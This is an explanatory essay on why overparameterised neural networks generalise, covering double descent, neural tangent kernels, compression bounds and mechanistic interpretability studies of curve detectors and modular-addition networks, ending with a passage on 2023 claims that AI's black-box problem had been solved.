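Statistics textbooks used to teach that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows, because a model that is too small misses real patterns and one that is too large fits noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) enlarged models past the point where they could fit the training data exactly, and found that test error fell again. They called this curve *double descent*.

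One experiment used 10,000 images of handwritten digits and a network whose hidden neurons kept their random starting weights, so training changed only the output weights. Test error peaked at 10,000 hidden neurons, where the network was useless for classifying new digits. With more neurons, the error fell below the lowest value it had reached before the peak. An ordinary network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits, showed a similar curve. Its error peaked at about 40,000 weights, one for each combination of example and class. A network of that size has only about 50 hidden neurons. Random forests behaved in much the same way.

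A small example shows what goes wrong at the peak. Suppose two training examples have inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.1). The correct answer to both is 0, but noise has changed the second answer to 1. A model with two weights can fit both answers only with the weights (−10, 10), because the inputs differ by only 0.1 while the answers differ by 1. For the new input (1, 0) it predicts −10. Now suppose there is a third input that is 0 in the first example and 1 in the second. The minimum-norm weights become roughly (−0.05, 0.05, 1), and the prediction for (1, 0, 0) is −0.05. The third weight now fits most of the noise, so the noise does harm mainly when the third input is large. With hundreds of extra weights, each fits only a small part of the noise.

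Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, worked out the exact curve for linear models. Their inputs are independent random numbers from a bell curve, and the model takes the minimum-norm solution whenever several fit. With 100 training examples, noise of variance 1 and p weights, the noise adds this much to the average squared error on new examples:

p/(99 − p) if p is below 99

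100/(p − 101) if p is above 101

In between, the expected error is infinite. At p = 50, 90, 110 and 1,000, the noise part of the error is about 1, 10, 11 and 0.11. Judged by these figures alone, the largest model is best.

But the model also has to learn the signal. Let S be the sum of the squares of the true weights. When p is above 101, the 100 examples determine the weights in only 100 of p directions, and the minimum-norm solution sets their components in the other directions to zero. On average this loses S × (1 − 100/p), or 90% of the signal when p is 1,000. Any relevant inputs left out of the model act as additional noise. The table gives the total error when S is 10, excluding the unavoidable noise in the new answers. In the third column, 50 inputs carry the whole signal and enter the model first. In the fourth, 1,000 inputs carry it and the model uses a random selection of them.

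| Weights | Noise part | Total, 50 useful inputs | Total, 1,000 useful inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always guess zero) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 110 |
| 110 | 11 | 12 | 119 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

If somebody knows which 50 inputs matter, the model with 50 weights is far better than the one with 1,000. The largest model is never the best in the third column, because either the model with 50 weights or a constant guess of zero does better at every value of S. The largest model is the best in the fourth column, but it hardly improves on guessing zero. The toy case therefore explains why error can fall again after the peak, but not why large networks are good. Belkin and colleagues similarly contrast what they call "prescient" selection of inputs with the common situation in which there are many weak inputs and nobody knows which are best.

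The same formula also implies that collecting more data can make a model worse. With n examples and a larger number of weights, p, the noise part is n/(p − n − 1). For a model with 200 weights, it rises from about 1 with 100 examples to about 21 with 190. Nakkiran's *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this effect, which Nakkiran and colleagues had also found in deep networks.

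### Double descent in real networks

Nakkiran and colleagues tested modern architectures in 2019 and found double descent both as networks grew and as a single network trained for longer. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports that wrong labels in the training data strengthen the peak in test error, but that the peak does not appear in all deep learning. The larger networks in its experiments generalised better whether or not there was a peak.

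Engineers rarely encounter the peak. For linear models, Trevor Hastie and colleagues showed that the right amount of regularisation removes it. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that it generally doesn't appear when researchers compare language models of different sizes. They think explaining a curiosity like this for its own sake may be no more useful than solving a puzzle, although it can still help test broader theories.

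Language models are different because many of them are not overparameterised. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 37 for every weight, so it could not have memorised them all. When a model sees most of its text only once, most passages are new to it when it predicts them, so the gap between training and test error is small almost by definition. That leaves the low error itself to be explained, and double descent has little to do with it.

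Even for images, it is unclear which side of the peak most networks are on. Belkin and colleagues estimated that a network might need around a billion weights to fit ImageNet exactly, which would put most ImageNet networks on the classical side. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the random-label experiment, in which a network with a few tens of millions of weights memorised 95% of ImageNet's labels. Part of the difference may be that picking the right label is easier than matching every output number exactly.

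### Infinitely wide networks

Linear models are much easier to analyse than networks, so theorists looked for conditions under which a network behaves like one. In 2018, Arthur Jacot and colleagues found that this happens when its layers are extremely wide. Write θ for all the weights, θ₀ for their random starting values, and ∇f(x) for the list of slopes showing how the output for input x changes with each weight at the start. For small changes in the weights, any network f satisfies

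f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x)·(θ − θ₀)

The right-hand side is linear in the weights, though it may be a complicated function of x. Jacot and colleagues showed that in very wide networks the approximation holds throughout training. With the usual starting weights, each of N neurons has an influence of about 1/√N on the output. If all N shift by about 1/√N in helpful directions, the output changes by about N × 1/√N × 1/√N = 1. In a layer of a million neurons, each weight therefore has to move by only about a thousandth.

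The behaviour of such a network depends on its *neural tangent kernel*:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

When a training step corrects an error on x′, the prediction for x changes in proportion to the kernel K(x, x′). For a single neuron y = v·ReLU(wx) with positive w and positive inputs, the derivatives of y with respect to v and w are wx and vx, so K(x, x′) = (v² + w²)xx′. Training this neuron changes v and w, so the kernel changes too. In an infinitely wide network the kernel stays fixed during training, so anyone who knows it can calculate the result of training without running it.

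In this limit, the architecture determines the kernel, and the kernel determines which functions the network learns from few examples. Simon and colleagues report accurate predictions of these networks' test error on real data, and double descent also appears in the limit. The model is linear in its weights, so the minimum-norm argument applies too, with the norm measured from the initial weights.

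The theory, however, rules out much of what people want to explain. If the weights hardly move, the hidden neurons respond to a given picture after training almost exactly as they did when their weights were random, so none can become a detector for curves or dogs. The network only learns a better way to combine random features, and for many tasks the theory predicts that a network needs far more examples than real networks do.

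Networks learn features again if their output is scaled to start out much smaller, because the weights then have to move further to produce the right answers. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights barely moved, though the error still fell. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the directions of the smaller network's three neurons.

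That result matters to the dispute over magic numbers because it shows that whether weights look arbitrary can depend on a single setting in the training recipe. Someone who looked at the second network's weights could probably guess that three neurons generated the data. The first network's weights still look like the random numbers they started as, and what it has learned is stored in tiny changes to them. Large models trained from scratch evidently do learn features, but there is some evidence that *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished language model for a narrower purpose, takes place close to the linear regime.

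### Guarantees from compression

The bounds of classical learning theory fail for large networks because they treat every network the architecture can represent as equally likely to result from training. An old remedy is to favour some classifiers over others before seeing the data, by assigning each possible classifier h a share P(h), with the shares adding up to no more than 1. This assignment is called a prior.

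The derivation starts, like that of the classical bound, from Hoeffding's inequality. With n examples, the chance that a fixed classifier's true error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). But instead of allowing every classifier the same chance of misleading us, allow each one δ × P(h), so that the chances add up to at most δ. Solving for ε gives a bound that holds for all of them at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

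true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A natural prior halves a classifier's probability, P(h), for each extra bit in its compressed file, so ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69 times the file's length in bits. The bound therefore depends on how far one can compress the trained network, not directly on the size of its architecture.

The method can distinguish true labels from random ones, which is the test Zhang and colleagues set for any measure of generalisation. Choosing 50,000 labels at random from ten classes produces about 166,000 bits of information, and a network that has memorised them cannot be compressed below that size. The bound on the generalisation gap is then at least 107 percentage points, which correctly gives no guarantee of generalisation. With true labels, the compressed file can be much smaller, because a network that has found real patterns doesn't need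 to store each label separately.

Getting a useful bound is still very hard. With 50,000 images, guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 points requires compressing the network to a file of about 1,400 bits, or less than 180 bytes, whereas the small Inception network in the random-label experiment takes up 6.6 million bytes. *PAC-Bayes* bounds help by considering a distribution of networks around the trained one. If small changes to the weights don't affect the error, the weights don't have to be specified precisely, and ln(1/P(h)) is replaced by a smaller term that measures how far the distribution differs from the prior. One can also use part of the training data to choose a better prior and apply the bound to the rest.

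Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained the first useful bound of this kind for an overparameterised network in 2017. The bound covered a small network that classified handwritten digits and had random noise in its weights, according to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025). By 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues could guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

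Generalisation is harder to explain in language models. Their error is usually measured in bits per token, and an error of b bits equals that of a uniform random guess among 2^b tokens. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives some of the most recent bounds, which are based on the number of internal features a model uses rather than the number of its weights.

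| Model | Blind guessing | Guaranteed | Measured on the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 15.62 bits | 14.84 bits | 7.37 bits |
| Gemma-2B | 17.97 bits | 13.60 bits | 6.43 bits |

GPT-2 Small is about as uncertain as someone picking at random among 165 tokens, but the bound guarantees only the equivalent of picking among 29,000, out of a vocabulary of 50,257. The bound is valid and better than random guessing, but it explains only a small part of the model's success. It also depends on having enough data. With 32,000 samples instead of 200,000, the bound rises to 20.11 bits, which is worse than random guessing.

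Bounds that rely on compressing the weights are also limited because they apply only to the compressed network. For example, the bound that Lotfi and colleagues obtained for Meta's Llama 2 covers a version with its weights rounded to two bits each, and the original model could in principle do worse.

### Wilson's case against the mystery

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) disputes the claim that deep learning defies the theory of generalisation. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, writes that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He argues that its well-known puzzles also arise in much simpler models, and that mathematics from decades ago already describes them.

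Wilson's favourite example is a polynomial with terms up to the 150th power. Fitted without a penalty, it would swing wildly between the data points, so Wilson adds one that grows with the power. The model then uses high powers only when lower ones can't fit the data. It fits a simple curve to points that lie on one, but it can also fit pure noise exactly, as in the random-label experiment. Wilson also reproduces the experiment's findings on CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that is equivalent to a model with infinitely many weights. Physicists had already described double descent by 1989.

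Wilson calls the common ingredient a *soft inductive bias*. The model can represent almost anything, but it is biased towards simple solutions among those that fit the data. The compression bound explains why this works, since a network that fits the data and compresses well must generalise. On this account, larger networks often have a stronger bias towards simplicity, and after training they can compress to smaller files than smaller networks do.

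Networks have no explicit penalty on complexity, and Wilson doubts that gradient descent is the main source of their bias towards simple solutions. He argues that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy a far larger region than those that generalise badly, so almost any search method will land there. In support he cites an experiment by Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues, who drew weights at random until they found a network that fitted the data. The method is practical only for very small problems, but the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones.

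Wilson considers it unclear why networks learn useful representations so efficiently. For example, they can learn that two photographs of faces turned at the same angle belong together, even though the pixels differ greatly. He also says that research into how scale strengthens the preference for simplicity is at an early stage.

### Where the preference comes from

Simon and colleagues accept that deep learning has a bias towards simple functions that generalise well, but they object that the harder part is still to show how the architecture, the data and the training process produce that bias. Wilson's polynomial is biased towards low powers because Wilson wrote a penalty that favours them, whereas nobody wrote such a penalty for a network.

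A more basic objection, from Sterkenburg and colleagues, is that the word "simplicity" has changed its meaning. The classical theory applied it to a *class* of models, and a theorem connected the simplicity of the class to generalisation without assuming that the world is simple. The new explanations apply it to an *individual* model that has small weights or a short file. Whether an individual model counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it, much as changing centimetres to millimetres changed which solution had the smallest weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for individual models, and suspect that people now rely on the word "simplicity" where they once relied on a theorem.

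Wilson would reply that the compression bound is such a theorem. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that it gives a good result only if the models that fit the data are also short under the chosen prior, and that this is an assumption about the data. Both are partly right. Once someone has trained a network, measured its error and compressed it, the guarantee holds without assuming that the world is simple, but it doesn't explain why the network compressed to a short file.

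They consider several ways to fill the gap. One is to assume that the world is simple, which they find too sweeping to explain much. Another is that the people who collect and label data may unintentionally produce data sets with simple patterns. That is plausible for a curated set of photographs but less so for text gathered from the internet, which is largely uncurated.

Madhow and Wang gave Wilson's argument from volume a firmer basis in *Deep lifts* (October 2026). They considered the "dumbest possible" way to train a network, which is to choose at random, with equal probability, from all the weight settings that fit the training data. They proved that the resulting network will still generalise if some much smaller network could explain the data.

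The idea is to count the ways a large network can contain a small one that does the task. Suppose the large network has ten layers of 1,000 neurons, or about 10 million weights, and that ten neurons per layer would be enough. The weights into those ten neurons need to be roughly right, with near-zero connections from the other 990 neurons in the layer before. That constrains about 10 × 1,000 weights per layer, or 100,000 in all. The other neurons can have almost any incoming weights, because their outputs have little effect on the ten. So the small network's solution takes up a large share of all the weight settings that fit the training data. Most of the bad solutions take up much less, because they need many more weights to have particular values. The number of training examples needed then grows with the 100,000 constrained weights rather than the full 10 million, apart from constants,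 logarithms and a factor for the small network's depth.

This theorem shows where a preference for simplicity could come from without gradient descent. It assumes that a small network can explain the data, which is close to the assumption that Sterkenburg and colleagues wanted justified. Nobody could make the random choice for a network of realistic size, so the proof leaves open whether actual training behaves like that choice. Madhow and Wang extend the result to data with some wrong labels, but their bound on the error grows with the network's width times the share of wrong labels. At a width of 1,000, the bound is too weak to be useful if even one label in a thousand is wrong, though real networks tolerate far more.

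If trained networks resembled the ones Madhow and Wang counted, both sides of the dispute over magic numbers would be partly right. Most of the weights would be arbitrary, but the network would work because of a much smaller network inside it that a person might hope to understand. The proof doesn't show that training produces such networks, however, and a network that compresses to a short file may still be hard to understand. Researchers have to examine the inside of a trained network to find out whether it contains a mechanism that a person can follow.

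## Small networks whose weights have been explained, 2020 to 2025

In a few cases, researchers have found a mechanism inside a trained network and tested whether it produces the network's behaviour. These cases are the best evidence against the magic numbers view. Most involve tiny networks trained on a single mathematical task, but the earliest detailed case involves a network that recognises photographs.

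### Ten neurons that detect curves

A group at OpenAI studied InceptionV1, an image recogniser that Google had trained on ImageNet. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues claimed in *Zoom In* that people can understand the features such a network represents and the circuits that connect them, and that different networks tend to learn the same ones. Other researchers doubted that single neurons stand for anything specific. Curves made a good test case because they are easy to draw by computer and the neurons that respond to them are only a few layers from the pixels.

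In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined ten neurons in one layer of a network. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves facing a particular direction, and less as the curve turns away from it. The network was trained only to name the objects in photographs, not to detect curves.

One of these neurons responds to curves rather than to clocks, though many of the pictures that activated it most strongly showed clocks. The researchers traced each response to neurons in the previous layer and found that the curves in the pictures were responsible. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 pictures by hand without seeing the neuron's activations, and the pictures with curves produced the strongest activations. When the group drew artificial curves, some produced activations 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average.

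The label "curve detector" is only approximate. The neuron fires, usually weakly, for 11% of the image patches it sees, and curves and imperfect curves account for only 55% of its total output. The researchers thought labelling errors and noise could explain the rest. They also found that barely perceptible changes to a drawing could shift the neuron's activation by several standard deviations.

The group then worked out how the weights produce this behaviour. The earliest neurons detect edges at various angles. Later ones combine edges into lines, and lines into small and then larger curves. A curve neuron has positive weights from each line detector at the positions where that detector's line would run along the neuron's preferred curve. All ten curve neurons have the same arrangement of weights at different rotations, so understanding one is enough to understand the rest.

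The strongest evidence for this explanation of how the network detects curves comes from a replacement that Chris Olah wrote by hand, described in *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021). Olah used the explanation to set about 50,000 weights in an empty network, without training it or copying the original weights. When shown the same drawn curves, the hand-written neurons responded approximately as the trained ones did across a range of sizes and directions, but they handled colour and texture less well. The explanation therefore covers how the network detects a curve's shape, but not how it ignores the rest of the picture.

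Lillicrap and Kording had described success as the ability to write a powerful network without training it, and Olah did this for one small part of a network. Kathleen Creel had doubted that a map of a network's parts would help much, because neurons are tiny and numerous. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) answers that the parts don't have to be single neurons, and a circuit like Olah's is a larger unit that people can follow.

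Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve neurons but spent months. They also missed part of the mechanism, because the ten neurons leave gaps in the range of directions. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports further curve features that fill such gaps. Neurons that had seemed uninterpretable contribute to these features. Some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to things as unrelated as cats and cars, so researchers cannot explain the whole network by labelling its neurons one by one.

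### Addition on a circle

The most complete explanation of a trained network concerns modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. On a clock with seven hours numbered 0 to 6, 5 + 4 is 2, because 9 is one full turn plus 2. The number of hours, here 7, is the modulus.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small *transformer* to add numbers modulo 113. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, components called attention heads move information between positions in the input, and ordinary neurons then process it. This one had four attention heads, 512 hidden neurons and roughly 226,000 weights. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, so it had about 59 weights per training example, plenty to memorise them all.

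Neel Nanda found that a small network trained on modular addition had learned to add by rotation. For example, with a modulus of 7, the numbers 0 to 6 sit evenly around a circle, 51.4° apart. To add 5 and 4, the method adds their angles, 257.1° and 205.7°. The total is 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2.

The network represents each point by its two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. These are about (−0.22, −0.97) for 5 and (−0.90, −0.43) for 4. School trigonometry gives the coordinates of the summed angle:

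cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

For 5 and 4, the results are 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and 0.87 + 0.10 = 0.97, which are the coordinates of 2. The last step gives each possible answer c a score of cos(2π(9 − c)/7). To compute this score, the network only needs to multiply the new coordinates by those of c and add the products, which the output weights can do if they contain the coordinates of every c.

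| Possible answer c | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 |
| 1 | 0.62 |
| **2** | **1.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 |
| 4 | −0.22 |
| 5 | −0.90 |
| 6 | −0.90 |

If all 113 numbers were on a single circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. The network therefore uses five circles and adds the scores. On each circle, every number sits k/113 of a turn beyond the one before. The five values of k, called the key frequencies, are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on others. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores 2.6.

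There is a good reason for the network to use several frequencies, but the choice of which ones is arbitrary. Frequency 14 would work as well as frequency 15 because 113 is prime, so every frequency puts the numbers at the same 113 points in a different order. The 3.7 and 0.4 in the rescaled XOR network were likewise arbitrary numbers with an understandable purpose.

### Removing parts of the network

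Nanda and colleagues found the circles with a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence of numbers into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong in the weights that represent the input numbers, and later parts of the network significantly used five of those six. A formula with one wave for each of these five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores (113 possible answers for each of the 12,769 input pairs).

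A formula can match a network's outputs without describing how it works, so the researchers also removed or replaced parts of the network, a technique called *ablation*. The output weights use ten signals from the hidden neurons, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. If the explanation is right, the network's outputs should depend only on those ten signals. The table shows the loss after each change.

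| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple wave formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten signals | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Replace the scores with the five-wave formula | 0.00000005 |
| Remove the ten signals and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Without the ten signals, the network's loss was higher than 4.73, the loss from guessing at random among 113 answers. Three of the simplified versions did better than the original, although Lillicrap and Kording had observed that approximations of a network tend to perform worse the more one compresses it. The gains are tiny, since the network was already almost always right, but they show that what the explanation leaves out was mostly noise.

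### Why it generalised so late

The network fitted its training pairs early but did badly on all other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called *grokking*, and Alethea Power and colleagues had first reported it in small networks like this one.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they could look for it at every stage of training. They measured how well the network would do with only the key frequencies, and how much worse it would do on its training pairs without them. They found three phases:

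- *Memorisation*, up to pass 1,400. The network fitted the training pairs without using the key frequencies.
- *Circuit formation*, from 1,400 to 9,400. The loss on training and test pairs hardly changed, but removing the key frequencies did more and more harm on the training pairs. The network was gradually replacing its memorised answers with the circle method.
- *Cleanup*, from 9,400 to 14,000. The remaining memorised answers disappeared, and the accuracy on new pairs shot up.

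The network had therefore learned to add before the sudden improvement, but until then leftover memorisation interfered with the circle method on new pairs. The researchers attribute the change to weight decay, the penalty on large weights, because the circle method needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, their networks never generalised on this task. Zhang and colleagues had found that image networks generalise without regularisation, so its importance evidently depends on the task.

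Understanding the computation also helped explain generalisation in this case. It didn't let the researchers predict when the jump would come, which they say would require a more general theory.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many small transformers on addition with a modulus of 59 and found that they often added in different ways. This is evidence against the idea that different networks tend to learn the same circuits. Some of the transformers used the method that Nanda found, which the paper calls the clock. Others also placed the numbers on circles but then did something different, which the paper calls the pizza.

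A pizza network finds the midpoint between its two inputs instead of adding their angles. On a circle of seven numbers, four pairs add up to 2:

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint from the centre | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 51° | 1.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 51° | 0.62 |
| 4 and 5 | 231° | 0.90 |
| 3 and 6 | 231° | 0.22 |

Since 51° and 231° are opposite directions, all four midpoints are on one line through the centre. Every other sum has its own line, and the space around the lines divides into slices, like a pizza. To add two numbers, the network only needs to determine which slice their midpoint is in.

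The clock method has to multiply coordinates, which attention heads can do. The pizza method needs absolute values, because it doesn't matter which side of the centre the midpoint is on. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When Zhong and colleagues varied how much a network could rely on attention, it switched sharply from pizza to clock as attention increased. In wider networks, the switch happened at a higher level of attention.

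A pizza network's scores, unlike a clock network's, should depend on how far apart its inputs are, because the midpoint of inputs such as 3 and 6 is so close to the centre that it is hard to tell which line it is on. In one network that the researchers reduced to a single circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75%. With only one circle, this network got 32.8% of its sums right, so pizza networks also need several circles.

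Both methods are easy to understand once someone has found them, but most of the trained networks fit neither explanation, even though the task is one of the simplest anyone has studied. By the researchers' strict standard, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others used lines or more complicated curves, most of which Zhong and colleagues left unexplained.

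Other studies have found more in common between networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same trigonometry in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract method that covers the known variants.

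Networks learn modular multiplication as well as they learn addition, but when researchers applied the usual Fourier transform, every frequency seemed to matter, which made a simple mechanism look complicated. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of transform, which suits addition but not multiplication.

With a modulus of 7, which means ignoring multiples of 7, each number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴. Multiplying 5 by 4 then means adding their exponents on a clock with six hours, where 5 + 4 = 3. The answer is 3³ = 27, which is equivalent to 6, as is 5 × 4 = 20. A transform based on these exponents showed that the network used only a few frequencies and multiplied by adding exponents on a circle. Someone who had tried only the usual transform might have thought the weights worked for no clear reason.

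### Two explanations of the same networks

Researchers have also disagreed about how a network works even when both sides could inspect every weight. The network's task was to combine rearrangements of five objects, of which there are 120, forming a mathematical group. Given any two, it has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) points out that the test pairs are new combinations of rearrangements already seen in training, so the network can succeed only by learning the rule.

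In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda offered one explanation, which extends the clock method. A rearrangement can be written as a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for their combination. A possible answer can be scored by undoing it after the combination and counting how many of the five objects are back in their original places. Only the right answer returns all five. The count is the sum of the numbers on the resulting matrix's diagonal. The three researchers proposed that networks do this with somewhat smaller matrices.

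In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the same set-up and came to a different conclusion. In their account, each neuron helps with a simple test, such as whether an object that starts in place 1 ends up in place 5 after both rearrangements. This happens only if the first rearrangement moves the object to the place whose contents the second moves to place 5.

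A neuron can check whether the middle places match by giving the five possible places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It subtracts one rearrangement's value from the other's, so the result is 0 if the places match. A second neuron with the signs reversed detects the negative results, which ReLU would otherwise set to 0. Twenty-five such tests, one for each combination of start and finish, identify the answer.

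Stander and colleagues supported their account by altering the network and observing the effects. But they concluded that even in such a simple setting, it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tested both explanations in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had worked out exactly how the neurons combine to give the answer. Both teams had missed a set of five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space. The most common matrices shuffle these arrows just as the rearrangement shuffles the five objects. The network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of arrows.

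This answered a question that Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had left open, which was why networks learned one type of matrix much more often than another of the same size. The less common type needs at least ten arrows, and therefore 100 neurons, while the more common type needs 25 neurons.

Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's experiments on a network that could not have worked the way Stander described, and found effects in the same direction. Passing such experiments is only weak evidence for an explanation, although failing them can be strong evidence against it.

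### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

Wu and colleagues needed a stricter test and used *compact proofs*, which Jason Gross and colleagues had proposed in 2024. Someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. Someone who doesn't understand it can still run it on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a long time, or do no work and guarantee only that the accuracy is at least 0%. A good explanation should allow a proof that is much shorter than the exhaustive check and still guarantees high accuracy. Gross and colleagues first tried this on small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers.

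For the rearrangement task, the proof has three steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly. Its symmetry makes all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements equivalent, so a single run shows how far the right answer is ahead of the best wrong one.
2. For each pair, calculate the most by which the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
3. Count the pairs for which the lead survives. If the right answer is ahead by 10 points and the differences can cost it at most 6, the real network must also be correct.

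The proof accounts for the real weights, so a wrong explanation can only produce a weak guarantee, not a false one. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and compared the guarantees.

| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Use Wu and colleagues' explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Use Stander and colleagues' explanation | 0% | not reported |

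The explanation by Wu and colleagues makes the proof about three times as fast but halves the average guarantee. That average is misleading, because the guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest. The researchers inspected the failures and found that the explanation didn't fit many of these networks. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of arrows. In the 55 networks without such defects, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

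This makes the test useful, because the failed proofs showed that the researchers did not understand networks they might otherwise have claimed to understand. All 100 networks had the patterns that the two earlier teams had reported, so those patterns alone would not have shown this.

The 0% guarantee for Stander's explanation is harder to interpret, because the explanation leaves many details of the weights open and a proof has to assume the worst case for each. Wu and colleagues admit that their assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. A low guarantee therefore doesn't show that an explanation is wrong, although a high one is strong evidence that it is right.

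### From small networks to large ones

These cases refute the strongest form of the magic numbers view. Nobody designed the circles or the arrows, and researchers found them in weights that had looked like noise. It is much less certain that they can do the same for a large model.

Modular addition is a limited test because it has a short solution for a network to find. Stander and colleagues say such projects succeed largely because the network's circuit reflects the true structure of the task. Lillicrap and Kording based their argument on tasks such as recognising balloons, and never denied that some tasks have short solutions. The curve detectors are better evidence against them because they come from a network that sorts real photographs, but detecting curves is probably one of the most regular things that network does. Language models also use periodic features when they add, but addition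 is an unusually regular task too.

Small networks may also be unusually clean. Nanda and colleagues trained theirs for 40,000 passes through the same few thousand examples, with strong weight decay, and its memorised answers disappeared only after thousands of passes. A language model that is trained on most of its text only once may never lose its memorised answers this way. Not all small networks are clean, though. In some of the group networks that Wu and colleagues couldn't explain, a list of numbers that should have been the same for every pair of arrows varied from pair to pair. These networks had larger weights and a higher loss than those without the defect, so Wu and colleagues suspect that training settled on an inferior solution.

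Size is a problem too. Nanda and colleagues note that analyzing one circuit in one small network took a great deal of manual work, and that larger models use many more circuits for much harder tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 12 million times as many weights as their network. Automation could reduce the work, but people would still need a way to check whether the resulting explanations are correct, and experts struggled to do this even for a network with one hidden layer.

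On the small tasks, researchers could always check an explanation against the network's behaviour on every possible input. GPT-2 accepts about 10⁴⁷ prompts of only ten tokens, so nobody can do this for a language model. Compact proofs would be most valuable for language models, but Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained errors compound as they pass through a network, and a proof has to allow for all of them.

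## Public claims that AI is or is not understood, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, the most complete explanation of any trained network was of one with roughly 226,000 weights that could only do addition. That November, an investment firm told the President of the United States that the AI industry had already dealt with the black-box problem.

### The claim that the problem was solved

The technology investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed new rules on open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Just after Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, the firm wrote to him to object. The heads of Replit, Mistral and Shopify signed the letter, according to Press Herald. The firm made a similar case to a House of Lords inquiry in its *written evidence on Large Language Models*.

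Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, made the claim at a US Senate forum on 6 December. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* also lists Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, as a speaker. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), Casado argued that open-source software is safer because thousands or even millions of people examine every line and find the flaws. He responded to the objection that nobody can explain the reasoning of AI models by saying that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem", but didn't name any of these advances.

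Casado's argument depends on that answer. People can read the code that trains and runs a model, but what the model does depends mostly on its weights. Publishing the weights lets outsiders experiment on them, which is valuable, but it doesn't make trillions of numbers easier to read.

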